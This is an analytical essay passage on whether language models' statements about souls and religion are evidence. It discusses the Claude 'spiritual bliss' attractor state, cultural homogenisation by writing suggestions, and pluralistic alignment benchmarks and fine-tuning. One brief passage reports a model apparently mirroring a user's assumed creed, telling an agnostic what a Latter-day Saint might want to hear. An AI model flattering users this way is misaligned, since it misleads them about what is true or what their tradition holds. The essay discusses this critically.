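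The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper objection to this kind of inference in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world and not the nature of the things in it. Newman pointed out that knowing a structure and nothing else is knowing very little. Let *A* be a set of points with a relation *R* between them, and let *B* be any collection with the same number of members. Pair each point *a* in *A* with a member *f*(*a*) of *B*, and define a relation *R*\* so that

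*f*(*a*) *R*\* *f*(*b*) exactly when *a* *R* *b*

The collection *B* now has the same structure as *A*. For example, three moments in order have the same structure as a spoon, a Tuesday and the number seven if we define "earlier\*" to hold between them in the right way. So the claim that some relation gives the world this structure is true as long as the world contains enough things.

The usual reply to Newman is to specify the relation. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) compares models' representations of words with brain scans of people responding to language, and finds that larger models' representations resemble the scans more. It answers Newman by pointing out that these are specific relations that researchers have measured, not just any relations. This is a good reply for brain scans, where researchers have access to both the representations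 and the scans. A believer in souls would have to identify the relations among souls independently of the text, but the dispute is about whether any such relations exist.

Specifying the relations may also leave the ontology open. A humanist, a Catholic and a Theravada Buddhist could agree on every thought a woman had during her life and on which thoughts led to which. The Catholic would add that a soul had those thoughts, and the Buddhist would deny that anything owned them. A network that represented the sequence perfectly would fit all three accounts.

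### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The language model behaviour that looks most like evidence for a shared mystical truth occurs when some models talk to themselves. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' safety and behaviour, Anthropic describes connecting two copies of Opus 4 with an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space.

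The pattern was very consistent. In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. Anthropic reports that it did not intentionally train the model to do this. It calls the pattern an *attractor state*, a condition that conversations tend to reach and then stay in.

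Lopez-Sola and colleagues found the same pattern in models from other developers. They ran five such conversations with each of seven models and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge which phase each conversation had reached. Sonnet 4.5 itself, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into the spiritual phases before the halfway point. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. A perennialist might take the first four as new support for Huxley, since models from four companies in two countries seem to have converged on the same truth when given no task.

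Feedback could produce the pattern without any such insight. Ko and Geiping (2026) discuss one explanation in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, in which each copy repeats its partner's tone slightly more strongly. Suppose 1 per cent of the opening message is spiritual in tone and each reply increases that share by a fifth. After 25 replies, the share is 0.01 × 1.2²⁵, or about 95 per cent. If another model's replies each reduced the share by a tenth, its conversations would stay ordinary. A small difference between models would then be enough to separate the four from the three.

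Other explanations concern the source of the initial tendency. Post-training may have produced an Assistant character that is warm and reflective, and that has little else to do when there is no user to help. Leisurely talk about consciousness may be associated in the corpus with Buddhism, Hinduism and New Age writing. The set-up may also contribute, because the models have no task and the conversation has to continue. These explanations could all be true, but they predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time.

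| Explanation | Prediction that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Feedback between copies | Starting the conversation with a different slight tendency, such as towards jokes, leads to a different end |
| The Assistant's character | The base model doesn't drift this way, and assistants with other characters end elsewhere |
| Associations in the corpus | A model trained without Eastern and New Age texts uses another vocabulary or doesn't drift |
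| The open-ended set-up | Giving the copies a task or a way to stop prevents the pattern |
| Insight into reality | Models with very different corpora reach the same doctrine and support it with arguments that people can check |

The evidence is patchy. When Anthropic let the copies end their conversations, the copies did so after about seven turns, typically without reaching the spiritual stage, which suggests that the set-up matters. But Opus 4 also reached that stage within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, where it had a task or role, so the lack of one can't be the whole cause. Two models from one developer can also behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

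Ko and Geiping's experiment suggests that conversations end in states specific to each model. They had copies of the same model debate 20 social and policy questions for 20 turns. The conversations began close together on a map of meanings and then moved apart, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places. The models also differed in style. When a judge model rated agreement with the partner from 0 to 1, it gave 0.84 to Nemotron and 0.12 to Grok 4.1.

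Their main score for the separation between models is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance from one model's end points to another's by the spread of the first model's own end points, and the researchers count any value above 1 as separation. But that distance includes both models' spreads, so the score is above 1 whenever the end points vary. Two models with identical end points would score 2, and four of the eight models in the table scored less than that. The repeated runs and the differences in style are better evidence.

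The same study also counts against a simple version of the feedback explanation. When the copies discussed a policy without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support and did not become steadily more extreme. Policy discussion may not amplify moods the way open-ended conversation does, so the study can't rule out feedback as the cause of spiritual bliss.

Little evidence supports the explanation from insight. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also a lightweight model, entered the spiritual phases, which counts against the argument that the three models that stayed out of them were not capable enough. The content also doesn't amount to one doctrine. A conversation in the system card ends with the characters for "one", "mu" and "emptiness", a gateless gate, and "Tathagata", a title of the Buddha. The gateless gate and "mu" are well known from Zen, while other conversations treat everything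 as a single consciousness, a view that is closer to Advaita and that many Buddhists would reject. One would expect this mixture from a model drawing on texts from different traditions.

Forman's answer to Katz doesn't help here because it depends on a wakeful state without content, and a model that outputs "[Perfect stillness]" has produced more text. Asking the model doesn't help much either. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, it described the conversations as positive and joyous, but that description comes from the same corpus and training. Feedback, character, associations and set-up could produce the pattern whether or not reality is one consciousness, so unless someone shows otherwise, the pattern's likelihood ratio for that claim is about 1.

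### Secular answers and mixed answers

A model's secular default is no better evidence for an ontology than its expressions of spiritual bliss. A model trained on the scriptures of every major religion might still answer that consciousness ends with the brain. That answer would not show that the model had compared the religions' claims and found them false. Predicting the next word does not require that comparison, and post-training can make a model cautious about religious claims without examining any of them.

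A physicalist may object that the cases differ, because secular answers rest on science. Some scientific evidence does bear on the mind, such as the effects of brain injury on personality. Whatever support this evidence gives physicalism, it would give the same support if no language model had ever existed. The model's answer adds to it only if the answer reflects something the reader has not already counted.

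Researchers could test whether a model's default responds at all to the evidence in its corpus by training small models on copies of one corpus, changing either the reported results of brain injuries or the number of authors who call themselves physicalists. If the default followed the number of authors and ignored the results, it would reflect only how many writers hold a view. A default that followed the results would be a more useful summary of the evidence, but it still wouldn't add to that evidence.

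Mixed answers from language models are not evidence for *relativism* about ontology, the view that what exists depends on the tradition or point of view from which one asks. A model may affirm the soul in one conversation and deny it in another, or two models may disagree about God. But the corpus contains disagreement, so one would expect mixed answers whether relativism is true or false. Similarly, five faulty thermometers can give five readings in a room that has only one temperature. Models that endorse relative truth after long conversations with themselves are no better evidence, for the same reasons that apply to the mystical content of those conversations.

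Mixed answers may show that a particular model is a poor tool for answering metaphysical questions, which matters to someone deciding whether to rely on it. They don't show that the questions are unanswerable.

### What a corpus can be evidence for

A corpus is direct evidence of what people wrote. Historians can use one to find out when English authors began to describe Buddhism as a philosophy, or how often sermons mentioned hell in a given decade. Even for these questions, they have to allow for texts missing from the corpus.

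A corpus is also evidence about the world wherever the world affected what people wrote. Thousands of books give the boiling point of water at sea level as about 100 degrees Celsius because people have measured it, and if it were 80 degrees the books would be different. We can ask of any claim whether the text would have been different if the claim were false. For the existence of an undetectable soul, the answer is probably no. For rebirth, it depends on the details. If children often gave accurate, detailed accounts of dead strangers they could not have heard about, somebody would probably have written this down, and researchers could investigate those cases.

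Religious and philosophical texts can be evidence in this way too. Many people in different centuries have reported that their sense of self disappeared during meditation. Their testimony is good evidence that such experiences occur, and a metaphysics that can't account for them has a problem. How strongly the reports support one explanation over another depends partly on how independent they are. A report from a monk who never encountered a rival tradition is stronger evidence here than one from a modern reader of Huxley.

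A scholar can check who wrote each report in a corpus, when, and which earlier texts the writer knew. Training discards most of that information by adjusting one set of weights on all the reports together, including copies, translations and commentaries. Someone who wants to use these reports as evidence would therefore do better to search the corpus and read the passages than to ask a model what they show as a whole.

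## What follows when breadth is taken for fair representation

A developer could accept that a broad corpus is no evidence for or against the soul, and still assume that a model trained on it will treat every tradition fairly. A hospital acting on the same assumption might let one model draft its letters to all bereaved families without asking a priest, an imam or a humanist celebrant to read them. Someone writing about her own family might assume the model's wording is neutral and put her name to it.

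### Effects on what people write and think

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, measured something close to the second case. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 of them, GPT-4o suggested continuations of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing a key.

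The most common suggestions were pizza or sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the favourite festival. In an earlier trial, GPT-4o did offer Indian suggestions, but only after the writer had given the text an Indian context.

On average, suggestions supplied 53 per cent of the characters in the Indians' pieces and 42 per cent in the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the Indians' writing moved towards Western styles, in both what they described and how they described it. Some presented their own food and festivals as an outsider would. The suggestions also cut writing time by about a third in both countries, which gives people a reason to keep using them.

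One of the supporting results is weaker than it looks. Indians edited at least one suggestion in 63.5 per cent of their pieces and Americans in 59.4 per cent, which the paper reports as a highly significant difference. But the test treats 100 resamples of the same pieces as new data, and the gap is smaller than the typical variation between resamples. The conclusion about style doesn't depend on this result, but it is drawn from Indians who take paid online tasks in English and may already have been closer to American habits than most Indians are. The participants wrote everything in one session, so nobody knows whether they wrote differently the next day.

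Suggestions can also change opinions. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people who wrote about a social topic with help from a model that favoured one view moved towards that view. Agarwal's own participants wrote about how they celebrate a festival. Neither experiment measured religious or metaphysical belief, so neither supports a claim that language models are making their users more secular or more spiritual.

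In such a study, researchers could ask people to write about a death in the family with suggestions from a model that leans towards naturalism, suggestions from one that doesn't, or no suggestions. They could ask everyone what continues after death before the writing task, straight afterwards and a month later. The answers a month later would matter most, because someone who has just typed that her grandmother "lives on in our memories" may repeat the phrase without having changed her mind.

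### One question and three kinds of fairness

A developer who wants a fairer model has to decide what fairness means. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, which would lead a model to give very different answers to a question such as "Should we bury my father or cremate him?"

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from a political term for the range of views the public finds acceptable. A model with this aim gives every reasonable answer. It might reply that Hindus usually cremate their dead, that Muslims and Orthodox Jews bury them, that the Catholic Church prefers burial but permits cremation, and that a humanist would leave the choice to the family because it can no longer affect the father.

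*Steerable pluralism* means that the model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. If a user asks what to do after a death and says that her family is Muslim, the model tells her that they should wash and shroud the body and bury it soon. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism in which the model adopts a single user's values instead of a tradition's.

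*Distributional pluralism* means the model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 60 per cent of a country's people would advise cremation and 40 per cent burial, the model advises cremation in 60 of 100 conversations and burial in the rest. This is useful for trying out a survey before paying for real respondents. It is poorly suited to advising a grieving family, who could ask twice and get opposite answers.

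The aims conflict because no single reply can meet all of them. Overton pluralism requires every reply to include the whole range of views, whereas distributional pluralism requires replies to differ from one another. Steering can also conflict with matching a population when a tradition's members don't do what it teaches. In a country where most Catholics choose cremation, a model that answers "as a Catholic" has to follow either the Church's preference for burial or the majority's choice. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that members of a named population may disagree, and suggest that a range of answers may be needed there too.

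Small traditions fare worst under two of the three aims. The Parsis, India's Zoroastrians, make up fewer than one in 10,000 of India's people and traditionally leave their dead in stone towers for vultures. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and counting an answer as reasonable if it reaches a minimum level of support, which would probably exclude the towers. A model that matched India's population would mention the towers in fewer than one reply in 10,000. Only steering would help a Parsi, and she would have to think to tell the model that she was one.

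### Asking for many perspectives

Prompting is the easiest remedy to apply. *WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 175 open-ended questions, such as whether science and religion can coexist and whether societies should preserve old festivals. GPT-4o then identified the cultural references in each answer and sorted them into eight classes: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, African, Latin American, Indigenous and Others.

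Their score measures how evenly the references are spread. If *pᵢ* is the share of references that belong to class *i*, and there are *n* classes, then

*S* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln *n*

The sum is the *entropy* of the shares. Dividing it by ln *n* gives a score that is 1 when all classes have equal shares and 0 when one class has everything. With eight classes, an answer that draws 92 per cent of its references from one and 8 per cent from another scores 0.13.

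That was also the average score of the eight models with an ordinary prompt. A prompt asking them to integrate many cultures and ways of knowing raised the average to 0.26, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.56. The researchers then built a system from several copies of GPT-4o, each told to represent one culture, and another copy that merged their contributions. This system scored 0.94. That score comes from a single model and the 0.26 is an average over eight, so the two aren't directly comparable.

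The score has a more basic problem, which a smaller example makes plain. Suppose there are four classes, Christian, Muslim, Hindu and humanist, and a Muslim family asks about a funeral. One model replies, "Christians, Muslims, Hindus and humanists all have meaningful ways to say goodbye." Each class has a share of 0.25, so the score is

−4 × 0.25 ln 0.25 / ln 4 = 1

Another model explains the washing, the shroud, the prayer, the direction the body should face, the need for haste and the mourning period, then mentions one Christian and one Hindu custom for comparison. The shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, with nothing for humanists, and the score is

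(0.216 + 0.260 + 0.260) / 1.386 = 0.53

The reply that would help the family scores about half as much as the one that contains no useful information. A reply that got every custom wrong would also score 1, as long as it included at least one custom for each class.

The multi-agent system was likely to score well on such a measure. The prompt for its Islamic agent, for example, includes an instruction to refer to the Quran, the Hadith and scholars such as Al-Ghazali when discussing history, philosophy or ethics. If each agent follows such instructions, the references will be evenly spread whether or not an imam would recognise the Islamic agent's argument as Islamic.

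The classes also don't match the disagreements that matter for a worldview. Mushtaq and colleagues describe the Western class by its individualism, rationalism and Enlightenment thinkers. A Catholic and a humanist would presumably both fall into it, although they disagree about God and the soul, so an answer could represent "the West" without representing Catholics. Buddhism comes under Eastern and the Bhagavad Gita under South Asian, so a Sri Lankan Buddhist monk could be placed in both.

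The remedy also reflects a worldview. Mushtaq and colleagues base their prompt on "multiplexity", a framework inspired by Islamic theories of knowledge that accepts revelation and intuition as ways of knowing alongside reason and observation. Many traditions would welcome that, but a physicalist who denies that revelation is a source of knowledge would find that the instruction to be inclusive presupposes that she is wrong.

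Developers can also train for breadth. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give the range of views by itself, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their outputs. This training would make the range easier to produce, but someone would still have to check whether the people who hold each view would accept the model's version of it.

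### Training for a better cultural fit

*Fine-tuning*, further training on a small set of chosen examples, can change a model's answers without a special prompt. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested fine-tuning on a World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?" They described 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and asked models to answer 100 times as each. They measured the gap between the models' answers and the survey responses with the Wasserstein distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

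The five groups that one model, Bielik from Poland, fit worst were all American, mostly young or middle-aged men. When it answered a question about God as an American man in his thirties or forties with a medium level of education, it gave a 5 about 90 per cent of the time, whereas 37 per cent of such men answer 10. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,180 answers typical of these five groups, leaving out every question about religion. The misfit for the five groups fell by an average of 16.8 per cent, so the model had evidently learned something about Americans' views on God from answers about politics and family life.

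The model had also learned to give higher numbers for everyone. Low numbers are usually right for the Chinese groups. The model's answers fitted these groups worse in 20 of 23 cases, and the misfit rose by an average of 50.2 per cent. The table gives the average distance for each country, with the figures after fine-tuning calculated from the changes that Czolgowski and Iyasele report.

| Country | Average answer of people (1 to 10) | Misfit before | Misfit after |
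|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 0.173 | 0.250 |
| Slovakia | 6.4 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| United States | 6.7 | 0.288 | 0.277 |

The paper argues that fine-tuning moved the error from one country to another, and the five worst fits were now all for older Chinese people. But the three countries' errors also ended up closer together than before, because China had started with the best fit. Whether the new model is fairer depends on whether fairness means a low average error, which rose slightly, or similar errors for everyone. The same method failed on a small Qwen model from China. After training on its five worst-fitting groups, all Chinese, the model fit four of them even less well, although with so few groups this could be chance. These results cover only one question in three countries.

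Each training example gave a group's most common answer, which leaves out the minority's. Suppose 60 per cent of a group favour burial and 40 per cent cremation. A model that always answers "burial" matches a randomly chosen member's view 60 per cent of the time. A model that answers in proportion to the group, with "burial" 60 per cent of the time and "cremation" 40 per cent, matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. A developer who rewards agreement with individuals will therefore prefer the model that never gives the minority's answer.

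Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found this kind of loss in six small open models. They fine-tuned the models on survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer 31 questions while imitating 80 real respondents from each country. *Alignment*, scored out of 100, is how similar a model's answers are to those of the people it imitates. *Diversity* is how much its answers differ when it imitates people from different countries. Fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every fine-tuned version. Diversity among the respondents themselves was 37.9.

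For example, the question about attending religious services has seven possible answers, and 39 per cent of people chose the most common one. Most of the fine-tuned models gave that answer far more often. One version of Qwen3 instead mostly gave an answer that only 6 per cent of people chose. Across all the questions, people used an average of 3.6 different options, the original models between 2.1 and 2.7, and the fine-tuned ones between 1.1 and 1.7.

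Following the majority explains only part of this. Only nine of the 12 fine-tuned versions chose the most common human answer more often than people do. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the versions answered "do not trust very much" every time, while 54 per cent of people answered "trust somewhat". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models default to an option close to most people's answers. But by the paper's scoring, always answering "trust somewhat" would have matched those people better, with about 80 points against 74, so something else must explain the models' answer.

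All these models had fewer than ten billion weights, and the researchers tested only one training method. Larger models, or training that rewards variety, might lose less. Even so, a developer who reported only the gain in alignment would leave out that the model had become worse at distinguishing a Nigerian from a New Zealander.

### Objections to asking for fairness at all

Some critics would reply that no tradition has an agreed spokesman, so nobody can say when a model has represented it fairly. Latter-day Saints call themselves Christians, but many churches that recite the Nicene Creed disagree. A model that answers "as a Christian" has to take a side or blur the difference. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by a broad group label can stereotype the people in that group.

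More specific labels are part of the solution. "As a Catholic" could mean "according to the Catechism" or "as most Catholics in this survey answered", and either of those can be checked. Developers can also ask several members of a tradition, including some who disagree with its authorities, to grade the same answer, and then publish the grades separately. Someone still has to choose the graders, but people who write textbooks on religion face the same difficulty, and we don't conclude from it that all accounts of Hinduism are equally fair.

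A second worry is that a model which adopts any creed on request will only tell its users what they already think. DeepSeek may have done this when it answered an agnostic as if it were a Latter-day Saint. But a model can adopt a tradition and still disagree with a member of it. If a Catholic who wants to scatter his father's ashes at sea asks for the Church's view, a model that represents the Church will tell him that the Church doesn't allow this, rather than look for a way to approve his plan.

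Assessors should therefore test steering with questions to which the tradition's answer is unwelcome, because easy questions can't distinguish the two models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar problem in decisions made for organisations, where models that followed an organisation's policy to very different degrees were about equally accurate in one domain. This reply doesn't remove the whole worry, because a user who hears only her own tradition, however faithfully presented, may never meet the best argument against it. The model could offer other views when she asks whether something is true rather than what her tradition teaches.

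The last objection is that some disputes have a right answer, and a model that gives every side misleads people. Sorensen and colleagues accept this. They want a model to give a range of views only on questions without an established answer, and they name false balance as a risk. But their definitions make it hard to separate these questions from the rest, because they count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The belief that the earth is less than 10,000 years old passes the second test because many people hold it, despite overwhelming evidence against it. Sorensen and colleagues propose that a model state how much support each answer has. It would need separate figures for popular support and evidence, though, and they noted in 2024 that models were poor at expressing certainty.

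A model can still answer the factual part of a question plainly and report disputed beliefs. In the hospital's letter, for example, it could state the legal deadline for burial or cremation as a fact, and ask the family which rites they want before describing any.
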